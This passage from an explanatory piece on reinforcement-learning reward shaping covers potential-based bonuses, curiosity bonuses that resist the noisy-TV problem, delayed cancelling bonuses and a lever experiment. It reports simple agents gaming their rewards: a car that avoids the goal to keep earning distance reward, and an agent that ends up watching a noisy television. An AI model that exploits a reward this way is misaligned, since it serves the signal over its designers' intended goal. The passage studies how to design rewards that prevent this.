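- A plain reward for distance made the car climb further early on, but it then learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the reward.
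- With distance as an ordinary potential, the best policy didn't change, but the car learned no faster. This may be because it lost the reward for climbing whenever it rolled back down.
- With the greatest distance so far as the potential, the car learned to reach the goal sooner and didn't avoid it.

The record distance doesn't fall when the car rolls back, so backing up the wrong slope no longer leads to a large deduction a moment later. Because the car sometimes sets a record by chance, the potential moves only halfway towards each new record.

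Prediction errors can rise as well as fall, so they don't fit the theorem directly. Lidayan and colleagues show how a designer could split a curiosity bonus into two safe parts. The first is an ordinary potential that rewards unfamiliar states, using the errors of a predictor that stays fixed within each episode. The second is a potential that never decreases. It rewards the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, and watching a noisy television can't keep raising that accuracy.

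They tried this on a row of eight states with a "television" near the start and a reward at the far end. When the original bonus had a high enough weight, a Q-learning agent reliably ended up watching the television. With the split version, it found the reward sooner than an agent without a bonus and kept collecting it. But they set the fixed predictor's errors by hand, at 0 for the starting state, 1 for the next three and 3 for the four furthest away. The potential therefore already guided the agent towards the reward, so the test doesn't show how well a learned predictor would work.

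### Can a bonus that cancels still guide the agent?

Bahrpeyma notes that theory explains well when an extra reward preserves the best policy, but explains much less about when it makes that policy easier to find. The two aims conflict when a later deduction exactly cancels the bonus, because the bonus can then guide the agent only until the agent learns about the deduction. Forbes and colleagues see this as an advantage of PBIM, since the deduction comes so late that the agent follows the bonus for a while before learning to ignore it.

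The best delay is therefore long enough for the bonus to attract the agent but short enough for the agent to learn that the bonus is later taken back. In the key-and-door task, D = 10 was the most reliable choice, and both versions with this delay learned in under two million steps in all three settings. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, D = 1 did better than longer delays but still scored below the plain bonus.

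The lever experiment shows how an agent can follow a bonus that cancels out over time without being misled by it in the end. After the agent has tried k levers, the bonus is 0.9(k + 1) − k for a new lever and 0.9k − k for an old one, a difference of 0.9. Trying a new lever also lowers every later bonus by 0.1, and at the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, the discounted sum of those reductions is exactly 0.9. An agent that tracked the count would therefore gain nothing from the shaping. The agent in the experiment had no record of the count, so it responded to the immediate 0.9 and explored. The Q-learning agent that kept going through room B also ignored the later deduction that cancelled its bonus, but that bonus returned in every episode, whereas the agent with the levers could receive the extra 0.9 at most 100 times.
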